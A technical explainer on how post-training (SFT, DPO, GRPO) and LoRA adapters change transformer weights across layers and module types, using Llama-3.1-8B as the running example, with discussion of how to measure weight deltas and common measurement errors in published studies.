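# Where alignment training changes a transformer's weights: layers, module types and the placement of adapters

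## Background: transformer weights, post-training and low-rank adapters

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. This model can continue a document, but it does not reliably follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Post-training teaches it to do both. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) uses the term for any training outside pretraining, including imitation of good answers, learning from human preferences and reinforcement learning.

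Pretraining and post-training both adjust the model's weights, which are mostly in a few hundred large matrices. Post-training changes some of these matrices more than others, and subtracting the weights before post-training from the weights after it shows which changed most. It is harder to tell whether those matrices are responsible for the new behaviour. An engineer who can train only a small set of added parameters has to choose which matrices to attach them to, usually before any of this information is available.

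### Inside one layer of Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3.1-8B, an openly released model with about eight billion weights, serves as the running example. The model first looks up each token of the text in the embedding, a table with one vector of 4,096 numbers for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. Each token's vector then passes through 32 layers of identical design. An output matrix (the "unembedding" or "language-model head") turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

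The vector that passes between layers is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. In each layer, the attention block takes the current stream as input and adds its output to it, then the MLP block does the same. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. A change to the weights of layer 5 therefore alters the input of every later layer, and a matrix that training left unchanged can still produce different outputs afterwards.

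Attention moves information between tokens using four matrices. The query and key matrices produce vectors whose dot products set how much each token draws on each earlier one. The value matrix produces the content to move, and the output projection maps the collected content back into the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that these two functions are separable, so changing the query or key matrix changes which tokens attention draws on, while changing the value or output matrix changes what it moves from them.

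The MLP block works on each token position separately. Its gate and up projections both expand the 4,096 numbers to 14,336. The block passes the gate result through a smooth nonlinear function called SiLU, multiplies it element by element with the up result, and the down projection brings the product back to 4,096:

MLP(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

*Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024), a paper on memory use in training, prints the full module list of Llama-3-8B, whose matrices have the same shapes as those of the 3.1 version:

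| Matrix | Input width | Output width | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 4.2 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 4.2 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 58.7 |
| Up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 58.7 |
| Down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 58.7 |

The key and value matrices are narrow because the model's 32 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values, each 128 numbers wide. The three MLP matrices hold 81 percent of a layer's weights, so any measure that adds up change over all weights will be skewed towards the MLP by its size alone.

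Outside the layers, the embedding and the output matrix each have 525 million weights, together about 13 percent of the model. The normalization weights, which rescale the stream before each block and once more at the end, total only 266,240.

Not every model has this layout. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) tabulates the designs of several model families, including Qwen. The smaller Qwen models use a single matrix as both embedding and output. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has 128 small MLPs, eight of which run for each token, so "the up projection of layer 20" refers to 128 matrices. The Qwen 3.5 models combine ordinary attention with a different mechanism, gated DeltaNet. A finding about "the query matrix" or "the MLP" in Llama has to be adapted somewhat before it applies to any of these models.

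### What post-training optimizes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to raise the probability of each answer token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. SFT uses the same objective as pretraining, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a human judge preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a simple classification loss could stand in for a separate reward model and a reinforcement-learning loop. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

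−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen reference copy (usually the model as SFT left it), σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference. Training raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one, both relative to the reference, and the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round weigh most.

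*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes a group of answers to each question, 64 in that paper, and each answer gets a reward. GRPO computes an answer's score by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of answers with positive scores and lowers the probability of those with negative scores. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can go, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a trained reward model, but work on reasoning often uses an automatic checker instead, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), where a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer 0. With those rewards, if two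 answers out of eight are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct, every score is zero, so the rewards for that question don't change the model.

*DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of SFT, DPO and GRPO in the same form, as the gradient of a token's log-probability multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 in SFT, while in DPO and GRPO it depends on how the answer compares with others. None of these objectives has a term that refers to a layer or a matrix, and even the penalties for drifting from the reference model act on output probabilities, not on weights. Where the weights change depends on the gradients, the optimizer and the structure formed in pretraining, so researchers have to measure it.

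### The weight delta

The object to measure is the weight delta, the trained matrix minus the matrix it started from:

ΔW = W_trained − W_start

Comparing one gate projection of Llama-3.1-8B between two checkpoints gives a table of 58.7 million differences. The starting checkpoint is a choice and needs to be stated. Meta post-trained Llama 3 in several rounds, each with SFT followed by DPO, so subtracting the released base model from the released instruct model gives the combined change from all those rounds. Measuring what DPO alone did requires the checkpoint from just before it.

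The size of ΔW measures how far training moved a matrix, not how much the new behaviour depends on that movement. A large change has almost no effect if it acts only on directions that rarely appear in the residual stream, while a small change can affect every token. Testing for dependence requires running the model with and without the change. The adapter capacity a matrix needs is a third quantity, which can be measured only by restricting training and checking how well the model still learns.

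### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way to impose such a restriction. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original matrix and trained two thin matrices beside it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W maps d_in numbers to d_out numbers, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, where r is a small number called the rank. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the adapter has no effect when training begins. The constant α scales the adapter's contribution. Dividing by r keeps the best learning rate roughly the same at every rank, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. After training, one can add the scaled product BA to W, so the adapter requires no extra computation when the model runs.

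A rank-r adapter on a d_in × d_out matrix has r(d_in + d_out) trainable parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, each unit of rank adds 8,192 parameters for a query or attention-output matrix, 5,120 for a key or value matrix and 18,432 for each MLP matrix. Rank 1 on all seven matrices in all 32 layers gives 2.6 million parameters. Published totals can be slightly higher. Thinking Machines reports 0.70 billion for rank 256 on "all" layers, while the seven matrices alone give 0.67 billion. An adapter on the model's final output matrix would account for the difference. Such differences matter when two set-ups are supposed to have the same number of trainable parameters.

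Using the same rank for every adapter gives smaller matrices more adapter parameters relative to their size. At rank 16, a key matrix gets adapter parameters equal to about 2 percent of its own weights, compared with about 0.5 percent for a gate matrix.

An adapter's rank r caps the number of independent directions in its update, BA. The update is a sum of r terms, each of which measures the input along one direction and adds some multiple of one fixed vector to the output. In practice, rank limits how much the adapter can learn. Thinking Machines trained adapters of rank 1 to 512 on instruction and reasoning data and found that the high-rank ones followed nearly the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed it for a while and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

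A low-rank update can be arbitrarily large, because even a rank-one matrix can be scaled by any factor. The finished matrix is the sum of the frozen W and the update, and *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that this sum is generally not low-rank.

A low rank also does not guarantee that the model retains what it had already learned. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the two methods on models that had learned the new task equally well. LoRA usually caused less forgetting, but with some settings of α and the learning rate it caused more than full fine-tuning did, at nearly the same task accuracy. They traced much of the forgetting to "intruder dimensions", which are strong new directions in the adapted matrix that resemble none of the directions in the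 pretrained one. Full fine-tuning produced almost none of these. Shrinking them after training restored much of the model's original language modelling ability, with little loss of the new skill.

Raising the rank narrows the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning but may not close it. Hu and colleagues observe that an adapter on every matrix, at full rank, can express roughly anything full fine-tuning can, but it might not learn in the same way. Thinking Machines found that large training batches hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and that raising the rank did not help. They attribute this to LoRA's product form, BA, because training B and A is a different optimization problem from training W.

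### Why the location of the change matters

The practical questions are which layers and matrices post-training changes, which of those changes produce the behaviour, and where to put a limited number of trainable parameters. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and froze the MLP, for simplicity and to save parameters. Later experiments support adapting all linear layers, and some adaptive methods also give higher rank to the matrices they score as more important.

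Developers often add safety training to a model that already has valuable abilities. Besides memory, they have to consider that this training changes the same weights that store those abilities. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) fine-tuned three reasoning models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals. Training all the weights made the models much safer but worse at mathematics, science and coding, a loss that earlier work had named the "safety tax".

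Other research had found that a few directions, sometimes only one, can control refusal. In the 14B model, however, the weight change from full fine-tuning had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers (stable rank is, loosely, the number of directions that carry a substantial part of a matrix). Xue and Mirzasoleiman conjecture that most of this change was unnecessary for refusal and damaged weights the model needed for reasoning.

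As a remedy, they trained a rank-1 adapter on the MLP matrices only. On the 8B model, which has Llama's matrix shapes, this adapter has under 1.8 million trainable parameters, about 0.02 percent of the total. The adapted models refused about as well as the fully fine-tuned ones and kept most of their reasoning ability, with slight drops in a few cases such as the 14B model on code. This fits the conjecture but doesn't quite prove it, because the adapter restricted both the number of directions and the set of matrices, and the comparison with full fine-tuning can't show which restriction was responsible for the result. The safety tests covered direct harmful requests but not jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals.

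LoRA no longer avoided the trade-off when Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave the same safety training to an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Their analysis of a simplified linear model had led them to expect this. In that model, the damage to the old ability grows with surplus rank (rank beyond what the new task needs) and shrinks as the old ability occupies more dimensions. On this account, reasoning tolerates some surplus rank because it is spread over many dimensions, while instruction following tolerates less.

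## How to measure where a weight change sits

Adding up weight deltas by layer and module type shows where post-training changed a model. A short script can do this, but choosing what to add up and what to compare the result with is harder, because different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two checkpoints.

### From two checkpoints to a grid of numbers

The two checkpoints should differ only by the training under study, but few public models are released in such pairs. For *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for released pairs separated by SFT alone. They found suitable pairs only for OLMo 2 and Mistral-7B, because most model families had no SFT-only version or had combined SFT with DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback. A team that trains its own model can avoid this problem by saving a checkpoint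 after each stage.

The next step is to load both checkpoints in 32-bit precision, match the matrices by name and subtract. For a model trained with LoRA, it is better to compute the delta, (α/r)BA, from the adapter file than from a merged model, since merging rounds the sum to the storage format. The norms of A and B can't replace the norm of their product, because doubling A and halving B changes both norms but not the update.

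Llama-3.1-8B has seven matrices in each of 32 layers, so the subtraction gives a grid of 224 deltas, plus those for the embedding, the output matrix and the normalization weights. Once each delta is reduced to one number, comparing rows gives a depth profile, and comparing columns shows how module types differ. The whole grid is worth keeping because a depth profile summed over all modules can be flat even if the query matrices changed mostly in early layers and the down projections mostly in late ones.

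### Four measures of size

The usual way to reduce a delta to one number is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖ΔW‖ = √(Σ Δw²)

This is ordinary distance, with every weight as one dimension. Squared norms add up across matrices, while the norms themselves do not, so a layer's norm is the square root of the sum of its matrices' squared norms. A matrix's share of the total change should therefore use squares:

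share = ‖ΔW‖² / (sum of ‖ΔW‖² over all matrices)

Both numbers grow with the size of the matrix. Dividing the norm of the change, ‖ΔW‖, by the square root of n, the number of weights, gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change, ‖ΔW‖/√n, or how far a typical weight moved. Dividing ‖ΔW‖ by the norm of the original matrix gives the relative change, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖.

An invented example with Llama-3.1-8B's matrix shapes shows how far these measures can disagree. Suppose training moves every weight of a key projection by 0.0002 and every weight of a gate projection by 0.0001, and that the key projection's weights were twice as large to begin with:

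| Measure | Key projection | Gate projection |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 4.2 million | 58.7 million |
| Frobenius norm of ΔW | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Share of the pair's squared norm | 22% | 78% |
| RMS change | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Typical size of original weights | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Relative change | 0.67% | 0.67% |

The gate projection changed more than the key projection in total, but the key projection changed more per weight. Relative to their original size, the two changed equally. Saying that one matrix "changed more" is therefore ambiguous without specifying the measure.

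RMS change is suited to comparing matrices of different sizes. Relative change is better for comparing models, because their weights can differ in scale. For example, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports a median weight size of 0.0099 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0177 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A change of 0.0001 is therefore about 1 percent of the median weight in the larger model and 0.6 percent in the smaller one.

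### The parameter-share baseline

The MLP matrices hold 81 percent of a layer's weights in Llama-3.1-8B (176.2 million, against 41.9 million in attention), so they would account for 81 percent of the squared norm of the layer's change if training moved every weight by the same amount. A finding that "most of the change is in the MLP" is therefore informative only when compared with that figure.

If the MLP accounts for 70 percent of the squared norm of the weight change, it has most of the change, but its typical weight moved about 25 percent less than the typical attention weight. At 85 percent, the typical MLP weight moved about 16 percent more. These figures come from dividing each block's share of the squared norm by its share of the weights, then taking the square root of the ratio of the MLP result to the attention result.

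The baseline depends on the statistic and on which matrices it covers. If every weight moved equally, the MLP would account for 65 percent of the sum of the seven matrices' unsquared norms, or 70 percent of the squared norm for the whole model, including the embedding and the output matrix.

Equal movement is a reasonable baseline because of how Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, sets its steps. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Miahi and Belilovsky show that multiplying all of a weight's gradients by a constant therefore leaves its steps almost unchanged. For a steady gradient, the step is about equal to the learning rate. They also prove an upper limit of 10 times the learning rate under PyTorch's default settings, and 1.41 times under settings common in language-model training. They expect real steps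 to stay near the learning rate, but this expectation rests on theory, and they had not yet measured the ratio of step size to learning rate during training.

Over a long run, weights whose gradients keep the same direction move farther from their starting values than weights whose gradients keep reversing. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight that moves the same way for 400 steps ends up 0.0012 from its start, while one that moves in a random direction at each step ends up only about 0.00006 away. A matrix that exceeds the baseline has therefore probably received more consistent gradients, but not necessarily larger ones.

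### Counting changed weights

The fraction of weights that changed depends heavily on the number format. Most released models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values lie further apart as they get larger. Between 1/64 and 1/32 (about 0.016 to 0.031) it has 128 evenly spaced values, so values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If an update is smaller than half that gap, about 0.00006, the weight rounds back to its old value. Miahi and Belilovsky put the threshold for any weight at roughly its size divided by 256. At the learning rate they used, 0.000003, a weight near 0.02 needs about 20 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changes.

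Those 20 steps add up in mixed-precision training, which keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights where small updates accumulate until they are large enough to change the bfloat16 value. Training purely in bfloat16 with ordinary rounding loses each update, so the weight in this example would never move.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the effect of format on a single GRPO run of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They counted the weights that changed from one update to the next:

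| Number format | Weights changed per update |
|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 99.5% |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 2.43% |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 0.61% |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 0.07% |

FP16 registers more changes than bfloat16 because it uses more of its 16 bits for precision and fewer for range. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports a similar loss of updates for Qwen3-8B, where only 1.27 percent of the weights with a nonzero 32-bit update differed between consecutive bfloat16 checkpoints.

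The share of weights that appear changed also depends on the interval between checkpoints. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared bfloat16 weights before and after whole reinforcement-learning runs and found that between 8 and 64 percent had changed, depending on the model. Even for the same training run, a count over the whole run can differ a hundredfold from a count over a single update.

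Some studies treat two weights as equal if they differ by less than a fixed tolerance, such as 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues object to this because the spacing between bfloat16 values varies with their size. For a weight near 0.02, the tolerance has no effect, since the smallest possible change is 12 times the tolerance. But below about 0.002, neighbouring values are less than 0.00001 apart, so the test can miss real changes. In all five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, more than 5 percent of the weights are that small.

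Zhu and colleagues propose instead counting a weight as unchanged if its old and new values differ by at most 0.1 percent of the larger value. Two different bfloat16 numbers of ordinary size always differ by more than 0.39 percent, so on bfloat16 files this test gives the same result as comparing the stored bits. On 32-bit files the two tests differ, and the choice of tolerance can change the result.

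Rounding to bfloat16 also distorts norms. If all the weights in a matrix are near 0.02 and each drifts by 0.00005 from its bfloat16 starting value, the delta between bfloat16 checkpoints is exactly zero. If each drifts by 0.00007, it appears to have moved by 0.00012. Matrices with larger weights lose more small updates, which can create an apparent difference between module types. Comparing the 32-bit master weights avoids this, if the training run saved them.

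Measuring whether separate runs change the same weights requires comparing their overlap with the overlap expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement-learning runs that began from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights changed in both by the number changed in either. In the query matrix of the 13th layer, the average was 0.58, compared with 0.43 if the same number of changes were placed at random. The runs therefore favoured the same weights, but much of their overlap would be expected by chance.

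### Gradients and activations are different quantities

Several methods for placing adapters score layers by gradient norm, which can be computed before training. *Aletheia* (2026) runs five small batches through the pretrained model and, for each layer, sums the norms of the loss gradient with respect to that layer's weights. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) estimates the gradient that a candidate adapter would receive at its initialization. This estimate peaks sharply at a single down projection, in layer 6 of Qwen3-8B and layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

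A gradient norm measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in a matrix at one point in training. It does not predict how far Adam will move the matrix, because Adam largely removes the gradient's scale. In a LoRA adapter, B starts at zero, so at the first step the gradient for A is zero and only B can have a nonzero gradient.

Adapter gradients also need their own baseline. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) measured the gradients of the B matrices over the last 200 steps of a GRPO run with rank 32 everywhere, and found 52.2 percent of the total magnitude in attention and 47.8 percent in the MLP. B has one row for each output of the adapted matrix, so with Llama-3.1-8B's shapes the MLP would hold 76 percent of all B entries. The model in that experiment has 28 layers and different shapes, so the exact baseline differs, but the nearly even split is unlikely to mean that the typical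 entry received the same gradient in both blocks.

Other studies compare activations, the vectors that a layer outputs. They feed the same texts to both models, record one vector per text at a given layer, and ask how much the collection of vectors has changed. Two measures are common:

- Procrustes distance first centres both collections and scales them to the same overall size. It then rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. The result runs from 0 for a perfect fit to √2 for no relation.
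- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations between texts. For each model it tabulates how similar every pair of texts looks at that layer, then computes how well the two tables agree. A value of 1 means the same pattern of similarities, so studies often report 1 − CKA as the change.

Both measures ignore rotation and overall scale. This is useful because two models can represent the same information along different axes. Neither measures where the weights changed, because the residual stream carries a change in one layer into the activations of every later layer. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) used an optimizer control to give every layer the same relative weight change. In small models with Llama's block order, activation change still usually rose towards the output.

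In the experiments in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026), only the query, key and value matrices had adapters, so the MLP weights did not change. The researchers intervened on the output of each attention and MLP block and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. The MLP blocks accounted for 58.4 percent of the effect. None of that share reflects a change in MLP weights, because the blocks were applying their original weights to an altered input from attention.

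### How measurements go wrong

Readers can detect many errors from the published numbers. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *How and Why LLMs Generalize* that SFT and reinforcement learning each changed about 98 percent of the weights of Qwen3-14B, by nearly the same total amount. Zhu and colleagues examined what appear to be the same released models and found that SFT had changed 81 percent of the weights and reinforcement learning 32 percent.

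Tolerance cannot explain this gap if both groups compared the same bfloat16 files. Zhu and colleagues' test already counts every stored difference, so a looser tolerance could only lower the count. Either the files had different precisions or the starting checkpoints were different.

Bai and colleagues may plausibly have measured weight changes from the wrong starting checkpoint. The total change differs by only 1.5 percent across two SFT models and one reinforcement-learning model, and the fraction of normalization weights that changed is 55.23 percent in all three. Yet with the paper's learning rates and step counts, SFT could have moved a weight about 12 times as far as reinforcement learning. If all three subtractions used a checkpoint that none of the models started from, the large difference between that checkpoint and the real starting point would dominate every result. The published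 numbers fit this explanation but cannot confirm it. A quick test is to compare the measured change with the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, which gives a rough limit on how far any weight should have moved.

The same table shows how easily total and per-weight figures get confused. It lists an "average change magnitude" of about 66, though most of the model's weights are far smaller than 1. Dividing the total by this average gives 443, the number of separate weight arrays in Qwen3-14B, so the average is evidently per array. The table also gives the number of changed weights as 1.44 billion, but 98 percent of the model's weights would be 14.4 billion. Readers can catch such errors by checking that the total, average and count agree.

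Incomplete sums are harder to notice because the numbers look normal. Zhao and colleagues plot weight change by layer, but their formula covers only the query, key, value and output projections. In Llama-3.1-8B, a sum over those four would omit 81 percent of each layer's weights. The curve is valid for attention, but it doesn't show whether change in the MLP follows the same pattern across layers.

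The study also combines evidence from different training runs. The activation comparisons use the released pairs of base and SFT models, while the weight changes come from models that the researchers fine-tuned on another dataset. A correlation between the two profiles is therefore weaker evidence than if both came from one run.

Subtracting weights across several training stages can lead someone to attribute one stage's change to another. Klear-Reasoner-8B was trained from Qwen3-8B-Base with SFT and then GRPO. According to Zhu and colleagues, SFT changed 99.4 percent of the weights and GRPO changed 30.5 percent. Someone who subtracted the base model from the final one would see a change in almost every weight and might credit it to reinforcement learning. They also couldn't recover the norm of each stage's change from the combined delta, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If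 a model card lists more than one training stage, the delta may combine their changes.

Finally, a single run cannot show how much of a pattern would recur with another random seed. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-1.7B in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, using a measure of which internal features are active together. Their SFT models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model. Two SFT runs that differed only in their seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, more than half that distance. Repeating the analysis on a different type of GPU shifted the result by about as much as changing the seed.

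SFT passed this test, since every SFT model was further from the base model than any two reruns were from each other. DPO did not clearly pass, because only one of the four DPO models met this criterion after 29 steps.

Chen and colleagues also show that a few reruns can give only limited statistical certainty, however large the effect. If training did nothing beyond the usual variation between runs, the base model would be no different from the k trained models, and each of the k + 1 models would be equally likely to differ most from the rest. The test therefore cannot give a p-value below 1/(k + 1). With four runs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.2, and reaching the customary 0.05 takes 19 runs.

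The procedure used for activation distances also works for weight deltas. It involves training with several seeds, computing the full grid for each run, and comparing the difference between two layers or modules with the spread of that difference across runs. For LoRA, the seed should also change the adapter's random initialization, because changing the data order alone captures only part of the variation.

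## How weight changes vary from early to late layers

After supervised fine-tuning, later layers have usually changed more than earlier ones. Two studies found this pattern in the weights, and a third found it in the activations of nearly all its trained models. The common explanation is that late layers are closest to the loss and so receive the strongest training signal. One problem with this explanation is that activations can change most in late layers even when the weights don't. The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed, and there is almost none on DPO.

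### Weight profiles after supervised fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 models and recorded the norm of the change in each layer's four attention projections. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the norm was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily from the midpoint, and exceeded 0.10 in the last layer. Those four matrices hold about 105 million weights per layer, so a typical weight changed by roughly 0.000005 near the input and 0.00001 near the output. Both changes are well below the bfloat16 rounding threshold for a weight near 0.02, so the same comparison on bfloat16 files could give quite different results.

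The activations of the released models also diverge late. In OLMo2-32B, CKA similarity between the base and SFT versions stays above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then falls to about 0.94 at the end. The distance between the two versions' average activations is below 1 for most of the network and exceeds 12 within the last five layers. Part of that jump comes from larger vectors, because the distance is not scaled by the size of the activations, which grow sharply near the output in both base and SFT models.

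Much broader evidence comes from Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape…*. They started 1,070 training runs on 12 base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 1,059 finished. The ten datasets covered general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks, usually with 1,000 examples each. The raw weight change grew towards the upper layers, but larger changes went with better benchmark scores in layers further down, around relative depth 0.6.

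These runs included both full fine-tuning and LoRA. On 1,000 examples, full fine-tuning took about 310 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, while LoRA took about 80 steps at 0.000002, so a curve that pools the two would mostly reflect full fine-tuning.

Both studies plot absolute change. If a model's late layers started with larger weights, the relative change could rise less steeply, or not at all.

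Later papers on layer selection often cite an older observation about LoRA, which concerns a different quantity. *LISA* (2024) introduced a method that saves memory by training a random subset of layers at a time. To motivate it, the researchers tracked the average norm of each layer's weights during training, in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B:

w = (1/T) Σ ‖θ_t‖

Here θ_t is the layer's weights after step t, and T is the number of steps. Under LoRA, the embedding or output matrix had a far larger norm than the layers in between, often by a factor of hundreds. Full fine-tuning gave a different pattern. However, the formula does not subtract the starting weights, so a layer whose weights were large before training gets a large value even if training barely changed them. The result was an early sign that LoRA and full fine-tuning affect layers differently, but it does not show how ΔW varies with depth.

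### Activation change across 240 runs

Billa fine-tuned 15 models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, in 240 runs on sentences from Wikipedia. Most of the models were transformers, but the set also included Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent network. Some runs continued the model's pretraining task or a close variant of it. Others used contrastive objectives such as SimCSE and Barlow Twins, which train the vector that represents a whole sentence instead of training the model to predict words.

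For each run, Billa compared the model's activations on 290 fixed inputs before and after training, at seven relative depths, mainly by Procrustes distance. The slope of a straight line fitted to the seven measurements is positive if the change grows towards the output.

The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 standard runs, which covered five set-ups: full fine-tuning with lower learning rates in lower layers, full fine-tuning with one learning rate throughout, LoRA, frozen normalization weights, and a frozen bottom half. The exception was CodeGen trained with Barlow Twins and frozen normalization weights. The other 50 runs were repeats with new seeds, tests on larger models, and the control described below.

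A positive slope doesn't mean a steady rise, as the readings for two models trained on ordinary next-token prediction show:

| Model and set-up | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, standard | 0.081 | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.068 | 0.105 | 0.147 | 0.795 |
| GPT-2 medium, LoRA | 0.083 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.071 | 0.104 | 0.574 |
| GPT-2 medium, equal-step | 0.254 | 0.159 | 0.179 | 0.212 | 0.261 | 0.308 | 1.07 |
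| Pythia-160m, standard | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.088 | 0.094 | 0.124 | 0.160 | 0.278 |
| Pythia-160m, LoRA | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.051 | 0.076 | 0.203 |
| Pythia-160m, equal-step | 0.373 | 0.805 | 0.956 | 0.881 | 0.767 | 0.702 | 0.479 |

In GPT-2 and OPT-125m, nearly all of the rise comes at the last reading, so the slope mostly reflects that one point. Pythia's profile is flatter. Part of the jump in GPT-2 and OPT-125m could come from the final normalization, if the last reading was taken after it.

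The fitted slope can also be positive when the change drops in the final layers. When Billa trained Pythia-160m with SimCSE, the change reached 0.98 a quarter of the way up, stayed above 1.1 through most of the network and fell to 0.57 at the end, but the fitted slope was still 0.418.

The LoRA runs, which used rank-8 adapters in every layer, changed activations less overall, but the change still grew from early to late layers. In Pythia-160m, LoRA reduced the change by more than two thirds at the first measurement point but by only about a quarter at the last. The adapted matrices differed by architecture, which complicates comparisons between models. GPT-2 had adapters on both attention and the MLP, while OPT had them only on attention.

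Slopes for next-token prediction stayed between 0.179 and 0.219 in OPT models from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and between 0.131 and 0.174 in Pythia models up to 6.9 billion. But all runs above 1.4 billion parameters used LoRA, so the apparent stability across model sizes is based on results from two training methods.

The slope was usually steeper when the new objective was further from pretraining. Billa estimated that distance by comparing the gradients that the two objectives produce at the model's last layer before any training. Distance and slope were positively correlated in eight of nine models. In GPT-2, for example, SimCSE gave a slope of 0.849, compared with 0.513 for next-token prediction. None of the objectives was instruction tuning or preference training, so applying these results to alignment is an extrapolation.

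### The equal-step control

Late activations might change most simply because the optimizer moves late weights further. To test this, Billa rescaled every update so that each layer moved by the same fraction of its own size. If U is the update that AdamW (a common variant of Adam) proposes for a layer, the control applies

W_new = W_old + 0.001 × (‖W_old‖ / ‖U‖) × U

Each layer's update keeps its direction, but its norm is always 0.001 times the norm of the layer's weights. The embedding and other weights outside the layers form one more group, which is scaled the same way. If larger updates to late layers were the only cause of the slope, the slope should disappear.

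| Model, next-token prediction | Block design | Standard slope | Equal-step slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

The slope became steeper in GPT-2 and disappeared in Pythia-160m. Billa connects the difference to the design of the layers. In a sequential block, which Llama also uses, the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added its output. In a parallel block, attention and the MLP read the same stream and the model adds both outputs together. Among the small models, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 combinations of model and objective for sequential designs, and in 2 of 8 for parallel designs. The count for parallel designs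 leaves out a slope of 0.018 for Pythia-160m, which Billa counts as positive when grouping the same results by objective.

The distinction did not hold at 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, where both designs had positive slopes and the parallel model's was steeper. This comparison uses one equal-step run per model. OPT and Pythia also differ in more than their block design, and Billa accepts that a causal claim would need models that differ only in that design.

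Pythia-160m's slope of zero is misleading in another way, because the profile under the control isn't flat. It climbs to 0.956 at relative depth 0.40 and then falls by half. The average of the seven readings is also about five times that of the standard run, although Billa chose the 0.001 ratio to keep the total change comparable. In GPT-2, the average only doubled. The Pythia result therefore reflects both a different distribution of change across layers and a much larger amount of change.

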